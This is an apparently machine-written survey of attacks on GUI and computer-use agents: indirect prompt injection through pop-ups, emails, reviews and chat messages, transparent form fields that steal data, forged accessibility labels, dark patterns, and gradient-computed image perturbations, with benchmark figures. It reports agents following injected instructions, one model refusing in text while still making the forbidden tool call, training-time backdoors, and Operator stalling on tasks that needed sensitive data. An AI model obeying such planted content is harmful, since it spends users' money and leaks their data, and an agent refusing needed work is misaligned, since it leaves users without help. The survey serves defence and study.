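# How GUI agents can be attacked through the software they operate, and how they can be defended

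## What is a GUI agent, and why does it offer more ways in than a chatbot?

A graphical user interface (GUI) consists of the windows, buttons, menus and text fields through which people operate most software. A GUI agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI model that operates software through the same interface. It receives a picture or description of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as booking a room or filling in an expense form, and the agent goes from screen to screen until it finishes or gives up. Several large AI companies offer such models, and developers run them in web browsers, on desktop computers and on phones. *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk* (Wu and Yang, 2026) advises against treating these settings as one, because they differ in how much of the software's state the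 agent can observe and in what side effects its actions can have.

A GUI agent has to read the screen to do its work, and strangers write much of what appears there. Anyone who can put a product description, an email or an advertisement in front of the agent can try to change what it does next, without breaking into the user's computer or having access to the model.

### The agent loop

The model operates the computer through a surrounding program, the harness, which captures the screen, passes it to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, describes a cycle of four steps: send a request, receive a proposed action, execute it and capture the new state. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, calls this cycle the "agent loop". It helps to divide the cycle more finely when studying attacks,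 because choosing an action and finding where to click can fail separately.

The loop starts when the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task and a record of earlier steps. The agent's observation is everything it receives at one step, and the screenshot is often only part of it. In a browser, the harness can add the DOM, the structured representation of a page that the browser builds from the page's code. It can also add the accessibility tree, a text description of buttons, links and fields made for screen readers. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a separate product for work inside web pages, supplies the accessibility tree, the page's plain text, and the titles and addresses of the open tabs.

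The model then interprets the observation, for example by working out whether it shows the results page or the checkout and whether the last click worked, and chooses an action. Anthropic's desktop tool has 17 operations, including clicking, dragging, typing, waiting and zooming in on small print. OpenAI instead recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write a short program that operates the interface, so that a single request can contain loops and conditions.

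Grounding turns an intention such as "press Save" into a particular element or screen position. Some models give coordinates, which Anthropic measures in screenshot pixels and Google on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. Others name an entry in the accessibility tree, and the same model may use either method at different times. A tree entry stays correct when the layout shifts, but coordinates can also reach things the tree leaves out, such as a control drawn as part of an image.

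Before executing the action the model requested, the harness can refuse it or ask the user. Google's service marks some proposed actions as risky, and the developer's program must then get the user's confirmation. If the action goes ahead, the harness turns it into real mouse or keyboard input and captures the screen again. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting an action or the harness reaches its turn limit.

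GUI agents do not always look at the screen between actions. Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot, all planned from one observation. Such a batch can complete a multi-step operation, so Anthropic tells developers who want human approval to ask for it before each action in the batch. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking.

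### An example: reordering a printer cartridge

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder the black cartridge for the office printer. The agent works in a browser where the user is already logged in to email and an online shop. The brackets mark content from outsiders, meaning anyone other than the user and the agent's developer.

1. The agent searches the mailbox for the last order confirmation, to find the model number. (Outsiders: everyone whose subject line or message comes up in the search.)
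2. It opens the shop's home page. (Outsiders: the shop, and the advertisers whose banners the shop displays.)
3. It types the model number into the search box and reads the results. (Outsiders: sellers, who supply titles, prices and photographs, and who may pay for a higher place in the list.)
4. It opens one listing and checks that the cartridge fits the printer. (Outsiders: the seller again, and customers who write reviews, ask questions and answer them.)
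5. It puts the cartridge in the basket. (Outsiders: sellers whose add-ons and discounts the shop suggests there.)
6. It goes to the checkout, confirms the address and the stored card, and presses the order button. (Outsiders: delivery and payment companies with notices on the page.)
7. It reads the confirmation and reports back. (Outsiders: the seller, if the confirmation carries a message.)

None of these people has to break into anything, because the shop invites sellers and reviewers to upload text and pictures, and anyone can send an email. The amount of such material on the screen also seems to matter a good deal. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five phone agents on 1,111 samples. Attacks hidden in user-generated content succeeded at least 30% of the time in Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, where cards written by users fill much of the display, and less often in apps that consist mostly of chat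 bubbles, short captions or media playback. The choice of app affected the success rate more than the choice of model.

The best-known way to exploit these openings is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read so that the agent follows them as if they came from the user. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of agents on Android phones, traces prompt injection to the lack of a strict separation between trusted instructions and untrusted text. A language model receives both in one stream and has to tell them apart by wording and context, whereas a well-built database program can keep commands and data separate. Training improves this judgment but doesn't make it reliable, and Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images that conflict with the user's instructions. Environmental injection is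 a broader term for any change to the interface or its content that misleads an agent, including changes that contain no instructions, such as a button whose label misstates what the button does.

### The decision policy and the definition of an attack

The rule by which an agent picks its next action is its decision policy. Nobody writes this rule down; it comes out of training. *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026), a paper on small computer-use agents, conditions the policy on the task q, the current screen oₜ and the history hₜ of earlier screens and actions. The probability of taking action aₜ at step t is then

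π(aₜ | q, oₜ, hₜ).

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) likewise treats the policy as a distribution over actions rather than one fixed choice. With invented figures, the agent on the shop's results page might click the right cartridge with probability 0.90, scroll further with probability 0.06 and click some other listing with probability 0.04. The formula includes the history because one screen rarely shows the whole situation. Including it also means that a sentence from an email in step 1 can still affect what the agent does at the checkout in step 6.

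An attacker usually cares about the outcome of a whole run. From a given starting state, the probability of a particular run is the product, over its steps, of two factors:

Pr(run) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | q, oₜ, hₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the true state of the software, of which the observation shows a part, and T describes how the software responds to an action. Let G be the set of runs that give the attacker what they want, for example those in which the agent buys an overpriced cartridge from one particular seller. Let Δ be the set of changes the attacker is able to make. A change δ from Δ is an attack if

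Pr(G | q, δ) > Pr(G | q, no change).

A seller who cuts the price also raises the chance of a sale, but that is ordinary commerce. So G should contain only outcomes the user did not ask for and would not accept.

The set Δ depends on who the attacker is. A seller controls one listing, a reviewer one paragraph under it, and a hostile website its entire page. An experiment that lets the attacker rewrite the whole page is therefore weak evidence of what a reviewer could achieve. An attacker can target either factor of the product. Most attacks change the observation so that the policy favours a different action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can instead leave the decision alone and change what the action does, by altering the screen in the check-to-use gap, the time between the observation and the click.

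*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, formalizes attacks differently. The agent holds a belief about the state of the world, and the adversary injects observations that drive this belief as far as possible from the truth. This fits a fake button, which the agent mistakes for a real one, but it fits an injected instruction less well, because the agent may understand everything on the page accurately and still be wrong about whose instructions it should follow. The definition based on probabilities covers both cases.

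### How a chatbot compares

The table compares a GUI agent with a chatbot that answers in text and has no tools. Many products sold as chatbots can now browse the web or run code, and to that extent they belong in the right-hand column.

| | Chatbot | GUI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of input | The user's messages and attachments | The user's task, plus every page, email, advertisement and notification it opens |
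| Channels people cannot see | Hidden text in an attachment | Hidden page code, entries in the accessibility tree, tiny computed changes to images |
| Range of actions | Writing text | Clicking, typing, sending, buying, deleting, in some products running code |
| Logged-in accounts | None that it can act through | Whatever the browser or device has open |
| Number of steps | One reply per message | Often dozens, each with a new observation |
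| Delay before acting | The user reads the reply first | Seconds between screenshot and click, with nobody watching |
| Reversibility | The user can ignore the reply | From easy to impossible to undo |

The hidden channels depend on how the harness builds the agent's observation. An accessibility tree can contain text that the app never draws on the screen, and *Not an A11y* includes an attack that uses this gap between what the person sees and what the agent receives. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) notes that tricks with hidden page elements don't work on agents that use only screenshots. These agents can still be attacked through the visible interface, including through small cues such as terms and footnotes. Removing the accessibility tree closes one channel, but the agent loses the more dependable way of locating buttons.

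Longer tasks give an attack more chances to work. If every step carried a 2% chance of the agent being fooled by something on the screen, and the steps were independent, a run of 20 steps would go wrong with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This shows why a failure rate that sounds tolerable for a single reply may be too high for an agent, though it is not an estimate of actual risk, since real steps are not independent and most screens contain nothing hostile. Steps also take time, and a web page can change a good deal during a slow one. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports 4.3 seconds per step for V-Droid, a phone agent built for efficiency, and more than 20 seconds for typical phone agents.

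The accounts an agent is logged in to largely determine how much an attacker can gain. An attacker can make an agent with no logged-in accounts waste time or pass on false information. If the agent is logged in to the user's email and shop, the attacker can make it send messages in the user's name and spend the user's money, and the shop's server cannot easily tell the agent's clicks from the user's. Anthropic advises developers to keep agents out of logged-in sessions where possible. If a task requires logging in, Anthropic recommends a dedicated account with few privileges and human confirmation for changes to the account.

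### A wrong sentence and a wrong click

If a chatbot recommends the wrong cartridge, the user still has to buy it, and may notice the price or the unfamiliar seller before paying. When a GUI agent presses the order button, the shop charges the card, and the user learns of the purchase from the agent's report, which may be wrong.

Some wrong actions are easy to repair. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. In the cartridge example, taking an item out of the basket restores the earlier state exactly. Cancelling an order before dispatch only compensates for it, because the seller has already seen the address. Disputing the charge with the bank a month later would count as difficult recovery. Typing the card number into a stranger's form is irreversible, because the user can't take the number back. OpenAI's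 guide counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, so the agent should ask the user before it types the number rather than before it clicks Submit.

Undo commands in ordinary software give little protection here because they restore only the program's own state. *Task-State Governance* (2026) points out that actions across several applications leave lasting effects outside that state. For example, pressing the browser's back button does not cancel an order. *Can You Undo It?* sets a stricter standard for letting an agent act on its own: the system must have the earlier state saved, have the authority to restore it, have tested the restoration, protect any work done since, and rule out irreversible effects on the outside world. Few purchases or sent messages would meet this standard.

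Another reason to judge agents by their actions is that a model that behaves well in text does not always behave well when it uses tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports cases where a model refused a harmful request in its written answer while calling the tool that carried it out. Under developer instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI has since replaced, refused in writing 266 times but attempted the forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79.3%). Someone who tested only the written answers would have recorded all 266 as safe. Under instructions that stressed safety, the share for a Claude model was 1.0%. The instructions evidently made a large difference, and the experiments involved tool calls, not clicks on a screen.

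*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorts threats to agents into three kinds. A threat is inherited if it carries over unchanged from the plain model, amplified if the agent's added machinery makes it succeed more often or reach further, and native to agents if it cannot exist without that machinery. Injected instructions already work on a chatbot that summarises a document, but a GUI agent encounters far more of them and can do more harm by following them, so this threat is amplified. An attack that exploits the delay between screenshot and click is native to agents because it requires a model that acts on the screen.

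### Who attacks, and what they know

This report focuses on attackers who are neither the user nor the developer and who reach the agent only through content it encounters. Agent safety research also covers two other sources of harm, and figures for one source do not apply to the others.

One possible attacker is the user. In *Alignment Is Local* (2026), a malicious user talks to the agent, for instance at a shared kiosk, but cannot alter its environment. The paper examines whether the agent refuses. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) also studies malicious requests from users. It found that a web agent followed 46.6% of them, while the same kind of language model without a browser followed none. This suggests that building a model into an agent can weaken its refusals, but it does not measure how often a stranger's web page can hijack an honest user's agent.

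The other is the agent that goes wrong on its own. Despite its name, *AgentHijack* (2026) tests how agents cope with common, non-adversarial corruptions of the interface. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examines harm that results from harmless instructions, and finds that systems of several cooperating agents complete tasks better but are not correspondingly safer. Such errors matter for the study of attacks mainly as a baseline. If an agent buys from the wrong seller in 5% of clean runs and in 8% of runs with a doctored listing, the doctoring accounts for three percentage points.

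Training-time backdoors are another kind of threat. Someone who controls a model's training plants a hidden behaviour in it, which a trigger later sets off. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such backdoors in phone agents.

Outside attackers differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and can use them to compute how to alter each pixel or word to make a chosen action more likely. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and relies at most on behaviour they can see. Cheng and colleagues use these terms slightly differently, describing black-box attackers as those who can change the environment and white-box attackers as those with internal access. This mixes what an attacker can change with what an attacker knows. The two are better kept separate, because a white-box attacker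 of a GUI agent also has to get the computed image onto the screen.

Several realistic positions lie between no knowledge and full knowledge. The seller of an overpriced cartridge may know only whether a sale went through. A more diligent seller subscribes to the same agent, runs it on a copy of the listing, and watches every click, possibly along with the agent's written reasoning. This seller can revise the listing after each failure, which makes the attack adaptive. An attacker who can also obtain the model's output probabilities learns how close a failed attempt came. Another attacker might take an openly published model, compute an attack against it with full access, and hope that the attack also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. For agents that run on large companies' closed models, an outsider will normally be in one of these positions, so a white-box result shows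 what is possible in principle more than what a seller could do soon.

### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rates per attempt and per scenario can differ widely. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and 20 of the 100 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 20%. The rate per scenario is also 20% if all the successes fall in two scenarios, but it is 100% if they are spread evenly, because the attack then succeeds at least once in every scenario. The rate per scenario is more informative when an attacker can retry many times with little effort.

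Studies also define a successful attack differently. *Not an A11y* distinguishes three outcomes: the agent accepts the injected goal in its reasoning, it carries out an unauthorized action, or the attack is completed. For example, an agent can say that it will follow the injected instruction and then fail to click the right button.

Clumsiness of that sort lowers the attack success rate, so the rate should be reported with utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, with or without an attack present. An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero and a utility of zero. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) treats this as the central problem in testing phone agents, since an agent can look harmless because it chose well or because it could not operate the app. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a set of tests in real Android apps, illustrates the difficulty. Agents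 specially trained for GUI work gave in to 40.4% to 44.3% of attacks, compared with 47.5% to 66.9% for general-purpose models, but they also had far more runs that simply failed, so their lower rates may partly reflect inability to operate the apps.

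## How can text and interface elements on the screen redirect an agent?

The simplest way to redirect an agent is to put instructions in text it will read. Someone reviewing the printer cartridge can add a sentence addressed to AI agents, and an agent checking whether the cartridge fits will read it along with the rest of the review. Visible text reaches the agent through screenshots, the DOM and the accessibility tree alike. Any of the outsiders in the cartridge example could add such text. A person watching the screen could see it too, but people use agents so that they don't have to watch.

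Other planted content works through the interface itself. A fake dialog gives the agent something to click. An altered label or an extra form field changes what an ordinary-looking control does or asks for. Some text is in the DOM or the accessibility tree but never appears on the screen. Most of these attacks require more control over the page than a reviewer has.

### Fake dialogs and pop-ups

An attacker's pop-up covers part of the screen with a message and one or two buttons, like a real prompt about cookies or updates. It appears in the agent's screenshot, and an agent that also receives the accessibility tree gets the pop-up image's alternative text, a written description meant for screen readers. The attacker could place the pop-up by buying advertising space, exploiting a flaw that lets outsiders run scripts on a site, or emailing a clickable picture.

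Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, inserted pop-ups into 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 web tasks from VisualWebArena. Each pop-up combined a short phrase about the user's request, an instruction to click at a stated position, and an "OK" label that made it look like a button. Averaged over all settings, five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic clicked the pop-up on 86% of the steps where one was present. The test harness ignored these clicks, so the figure does not measure the damage they might have caused.

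The attacker in this experiment knew what the user had asked for, which an advertiser normally would not, so Zhang and colleagues also had a language model guess the request from the rest of the screen. With the guessed request, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for a desktop agent that used only screenshots, from 91.8% to 34.4% for one that also had the accessibility tree, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for a web agent with the tree. These lower rates are closer to what an advertiser could have achieved in 2024, but they are measured per step. Where the per-step rate was below 20%, the share of tasks with at least one such click was usually several times higher.

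The same experiments show which parts of the pop-up mattered. Agents clicked a blank pop-up on at most 3.7% of steps, while halving the size of one with text lowered the click rate by only a few percentage points. Marking the pop-up as an advertisement left the click rate above 55% in every setting. Removing the alternative text reduced the click rate from 91.8% to 68.1% on the desktop and from 62.1% to 42.9% on the web, so agents with the accessibility tree were influenced by both the tree and the screenshot. The screenshot agent clicked a fake virus warning on 90.0% of steps, but the web agent with the tree did so on only 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training on text helps a model recognise such a warning when it arrives as text.

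For about a year, newer models did little better. In *WAREX* (2025), the best of three agents clicked a malicious pop-up 87% of the time, and *SecureWebArena* (2025) found pop-up success rates between 76.67% and 100%. Test design may explain part of this. According to *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, earlier tests often used fixed pop-ups that the agent could not dismiss. That paper bases its pop-ups on the agent's last three screens and gives each one a button to accept and a button to reject. The attack counts as successful only if the agent clicks the accept button. An attack that fails can still keep the agent from finishing its task. In *FocusAgent* (2025), pop-ups did not hijack an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its task success fell from 58.8% to 20.2%.

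Models differ sharply in how often they engage with planted content. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through the same harness on nine simulated websites. GPT-4o, released in 2024, engaged with 83.3% of pop-ups and completed the attacker's goal in 42.3% of runs. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of any type of planted web content, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. The improvement seems recent, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had an average engagement rate of 69.1%. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) also found newer models resistant in a hand-built retest, with one attempted compromise in 30 pop-up runs.

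*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports much higher attack success rates. Pop-ups posing as a check that the visitor is human, combined with a prompt to download a file, compromised a computer-use agent in every run and a browser agent in more than 93% of runs. When the attacker revised the pop-ups in response to defences, every combination of pop-up and goal succeeded at least 78.0% of the time, averaged over the defences tested. Low attack success rates with older pop-up designs are therefore poor evidence that an agent will withstand a new one.

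### Pop-ups compared with messages and emails

Malicious instructions can appear in a pop-up that interrupts the agent's task or in an email, which is often what the user asked the agent to read. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests both on copies of five well-known platforms. Each of its 306 cases pairs an ordinary request with a visible instruction to do something harmful, such as uploading or deleting a private file. The instruction appears as a pop-up advertisement on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, as a chat message on Messenger, and as an email in the mail client. The attacker knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works. Anyone could send the messages and emails, but the pop-ups would require an advertising system that accepts interactive windows.

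For each platform, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent attempted the malicious task, followed by the percentage in which it completed the task. Agents marked "Browser" could use only the web, while those marked "Computer" could also use the machine's files and command line.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
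| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100.0 / 96.5 | 100.0 / 84.2 | 100.0 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100.0 / 87.7 | 100.0 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 98.3 | 100.0 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 100.0 / 96.5 | 100.0 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
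| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 100.0 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100.0 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 100.0 / 79.0 | 100.0 / 75.4 | 100.0 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

The browser agents attempted nearly every task given in a pop-up. Cao and colleagues attribute the computer agents' lower rates partly to defences that Anthropic builds into its harness. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more of the pop-up tasks on Messenger inside that harness (46.2%) than outside it (16.7%). The two groups also faced different cases. The browser agents received only the 28.4% of cases that required no access to the computer itself. That is about 87 cases across five platforms, so some of their percentages are based on very few cases.

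A malicious instruction is more dangerous when it fits the user's task than when it interrupts it. Cao and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the email platform and changed only the legitimate request. The agent attempted the malicious task in 96.67% of cases when the user wanted replies to emails, compared with 16.67% when the user wanted a summary. Replying already involves sending things, so an instruction to send one more looks plausible. This would also explain why the computer agents did best on BBC News, where the task was to summarise the day's stories and a pop-up asking for files was unrelated. These agents recognised the attack in fewer than 16% of cases on email, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in about two thirds of cases on BBC News.

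### Labels, form fields and text that nobody sees

An agent decides what a control does largely from its label. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an accessibility-tree snapshot as listing each element's role, label, and description, and whether it has the keyboard focus. The snapshot reduces a field that takes more than 100 lines of page code to a few lines of text, but nothing guarantees that the label is true. Whoever controls the page's code can put the label "recipient name" on a field that sends its contents elsewhere. In practice, that is the site's operator, someone who has broken into the site, or the supplier of a code library the site uses.

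In *EIA* (short for "environmental injection attack"), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) turned this into a way to steal personal data. They copied a real form field, made the copy fully transparent, and wrote in its accessibility label that this was the right place for, say, the user's email address. One second after the agent typed into the copy, a script sent the data away and then deleted the copy. The agent carried on with its task, and the user would have noticed nothing. They tested the attack on saved pages from real websites, at 177 steps where an agent had to enter personal information.

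The attack succeeded on up to 70% of steps with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. That rate was for a copy placed just above the real field, and the average across all positions was 38%. Weaker models leaked less, mainly because they were less capable of completing the tasks. The smallest completed only 10% of steps correctly even without an attack.

Liao and colleagues also tried to steal the user's whole request, which can reveal where someone is travelling and when. This attack failed every time when the text was invisible. SeeAct, the agent they attacked, first decides what to do from the screenshot, then uses the page code to find the right element. Invisible text could mislead the second stage about where to type, but the first stage had already decided what to type. When the researchers raised the text's opacity from 0 to 0.2, making it faintly visible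 in the screenshot, GPT-4V gave away the full request on up to 16% of steps.

The smaller number, for stealing the full request, may be more important. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who controls a page's code can already copy whatever a person types into its ordinary fields, even without an agent. But a person never types the full request into the page, so stealing it requires an agent.

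The attack in *GapLeak* (2026) requires only control of a legitimate web form, with no persuasive text. The agent leaks information while filling in the form but keeps pursuing the user's task throughout, so a filter that looks for injected instructions may find nothing. However, Saban rewrote labels and pre-filled fields in 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and redirected neither model. Those attacks were written by hand, without an automatic search for better ones.

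Visible text can also interfere with grounding when the model picks a page element by its identifier. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this against Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, with text on a page that forges an identifier in the summary sent to the model. The extension did show the user a confirmation dialog before the click. Because the forgery consists of text, it weakens the distinction between what a site's operator can do and what someone who posts a review can do.

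Showing the agent a screenshot as well as the accessibility tree does not necessarily help. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared the two set-ups with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 with a screenshot added, a difference that chance could easily explain. The comparison is also weak because the agent completed only about a tenth of its legitimate tasks in either set-up. On phones, attackers have fewer ways to reach the agent through hidden content because, as *MobileProbe* (2026) explains, Android's separation between apps largely prevents outsiders from altering another app's page code.

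### Fine print, and how people compare

All these attacks raise the question of whether a person would have done better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, tested agents and people on the same pages. They took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, in areas such as air travel, health and government services, and altered each page in six ways, which gave 234 adversarial pages:

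- **Fine print:** a privacy policy pops up with commands buried in its long text, along with language that makes the data collection sound legitimate.
- **Extra field:** the form asks for something irrelevant and sensitive, such as a credit score when the user is looking up a flight.
- **Phishing link:** a link leads to another page that asks for private information.
- **Deceptive default:** a switch for a paid membership is already on.
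- **Manipulative friction:** emotional wording urges the visitor to switch on a paid membership, and a further pop-up argues against cancelling.
- **Freezing link:** a link freezes the page for two seconds each time someone clicks it.

The site's operator, or someone who has taken over the site, could make any of these changes, but a reviewer could not add a switch or a privacy policy.

Six agents worked through all 234 pages. They were Operator, OpenAI's commercial agent at the time, and five models in an open-source browser harness. Each agent received a fictional person's details and an instruction to be careful with privacy. The 39 human participants, recruited online in the United States, played the same fictional person, and each did six tasks, one per attack type. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

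| | Fine print | Extra field | Phishing link | Deceptive default | Manipulative friction | Freezing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 17.9 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 23.1 | 38.5 | 97.4 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.4 | 76.9 | 38.5 | 87.2 | 2.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.0 | 25.6 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0 | 17.9 | 5.1 | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
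| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| People | 89.7 | 74.4 | 38.5 | 76.9 or 35.9 | 69.2 or 66.7 | 10.3 |

Two of the human results have two figures each because the paper's results table (first figure) and its discussion (second figure) differ. The difference is small for manipulative friction, but for deceptive defaults it changes the conclusion. If 35.9% is right, people notice pre-set switches far more often than agents do, as Chen and colleagues argue. If 76.9% is right, people did slightly worse than Operator and only somewhat better than Claude.

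People and agents both did badly on the fine print. The agents read the whole policy and gave its buried commands the same weight as the rest of the page, while most of the people did not read it, and 38 of the 39 accepted it. The criteria for failure also differed. An agent failed if it carried out the hidden command, for instance by opening a phishing page and entering private data there, while a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering inappropriate data. The failure rates of 89.7% for people and 74.4% for Claude therefore measure slightly different mistakes.

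People and agents differed most clearly on manipulative friction, where two thirds of the people gave in and almost no agent did. This doesn't show good judgment by the agents. The attack worked only if the visitor switched something on, whereas the deceptive default worked if the visitor left a switch alone. An agent that does only what its task requires will therefore resist the first and fall for the second, without understanding either. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a separate study of manipulative design, gives a similar explanation. It attributes human failures to mental shortcuts and habitual compliance, and agents' failures to gaps in procedure and to putting the task before protecting the user.

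Operator's low rates came with low task completion. It completed between 25.6% and 51.3% of tasks, depending on the attack, because it stopped or asked the user whenever it encountered sensitive information, even when the task required that information. Most of the other agents completed over 80%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not reliably prevent such failures. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because the participants did the tasks themselves and never supervised an agent. The participants also had nothing at stake. They were paid three dollars to enter a fictional person's details, and may have been less careful than they would be with their own. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* did examine oversight, and found that it brings its own problems, including narrowed attention and a heavier mental load.

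The study also doesn't establish whether the agents were misled by screenshots or by a text version of the page. Chen and colleagues describe all six as working from screenshots, but Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 accept only text, so those two must have read a text version.

### Does wording matter more than appearance?

Fine print worked well despite being inconspicuous, which suggests that an attack's wording matters more than how striking it looks. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make this claim directly in *EVA*. They placed pop-ups on copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube, and first varied the appearance while keeping the text constant. They tested 18 versions on 100 tasks, combining three sizes, three horizontal positions, and black or red highlighting. The attack's success rate stayed between 13.3% and 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and between 28.3% and 40.0% for GPT-4V.

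They then fixed the appearance and changed the text. After each failure, a program classified whether the agent had rejected the pop-up or overlooked it, and rewrote the message to sound more official or more urgent accordingly. The attack's success rate rose from an average of 16.2% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, and from an average of 23.6% to 61.4% for GPT-4V. Zhang and colleagues' tests with blank pop-ups also suggest that the text matters more than the appearance, as does the small effect of halving a pop-up's size.

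This is good evidence that wording matters a great deal once a pop-up is legible. It is weaker evidence that wording matters more than appearance, because the text improved through feedback from the agent's failures, while the appearance came from a short list fixed in advance. A fair test would give both the same number of guided revisions. Every version on the list was also an opaque box on a white background, and none varied its resemblance to a genuine system window. Even so, appearance made a difference for GPT-4V, where the most effective version succeeded about 40% more often than the least effective one.

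The two halves of the comparison also aren't exactly comparable. GPT-4V's starting average of 23.6% is below every result in the appearance test, so the tasks or the starting text must have differed. Better wording did not always help, since on Gmail the rewritten messages fooled GPT-4V in 18.5% of cases, compared with 26.4% for the original ones. Both models are now old, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the appearance test on the other three agents in their study.

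*SecureWebArena* draws the opposite conclusion, that attacks on visual perception generally work better than attacks on meaning. But it counts pop-ups and advertisements as visual attacks even though they contain words, so its ranking cannot separate the effect of appearance from the effect of meaning. Neither study varied a pop-up's look and message together, so neither tested whether the look makes the message more believable. The comparison also excludes computed changes to an image, which contain no message.

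## Can an image that looks harmless to people redirect an agent?

An image can redirect an agent without containing any words. The attacker takes an ordinary image, such as a seller's photograph of a printer cartridge, and uses a computer to search for small pixel changes, called adversarial perturbations, that push the model towards an action the attacker has chosen. A person still sees a cartridge, and a filter that looks for injected instructions finds no text. Such images have redirected many agents built on openly published models, but there is much weaker evidence that they work against closed commercial models.

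### How an attacker computes the image

A digital image stores three numbers for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Let x be the original image, δ the list of changes to its numbers, and a* the action the attacker wants. With π as the agent's decision policy, the attacker tries to

maximise log π(a* | q, o(x + δ), h), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here o(x + δ) is the screenshot containing the altered image, and q and h are the task and the history, as before. A model writes its action piece by piece, so the action's probability is a product of many probabilities, which the logarithm turns into a sum for convenience. The condition on the right is the maximum-change bound, often written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no single number in the image may change by more than ε.

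If a pixel has red 120, green 200 and blue 64, and ε is 8, the attacker can set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208 and blue from 56 to 72. If ε is 32, red can range from 88 to 152. Each value has little influence on the model by itself, but a product photograph of 157 by 220 pixels contains 103,620 such values, and the attacker can move each one in whichever direction helps the attack.

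A white-box attacker finds those directions by calculating the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number makes a* more likely. The attacker's program moves each number a small step in that direction, pulls back any that went past the bound, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

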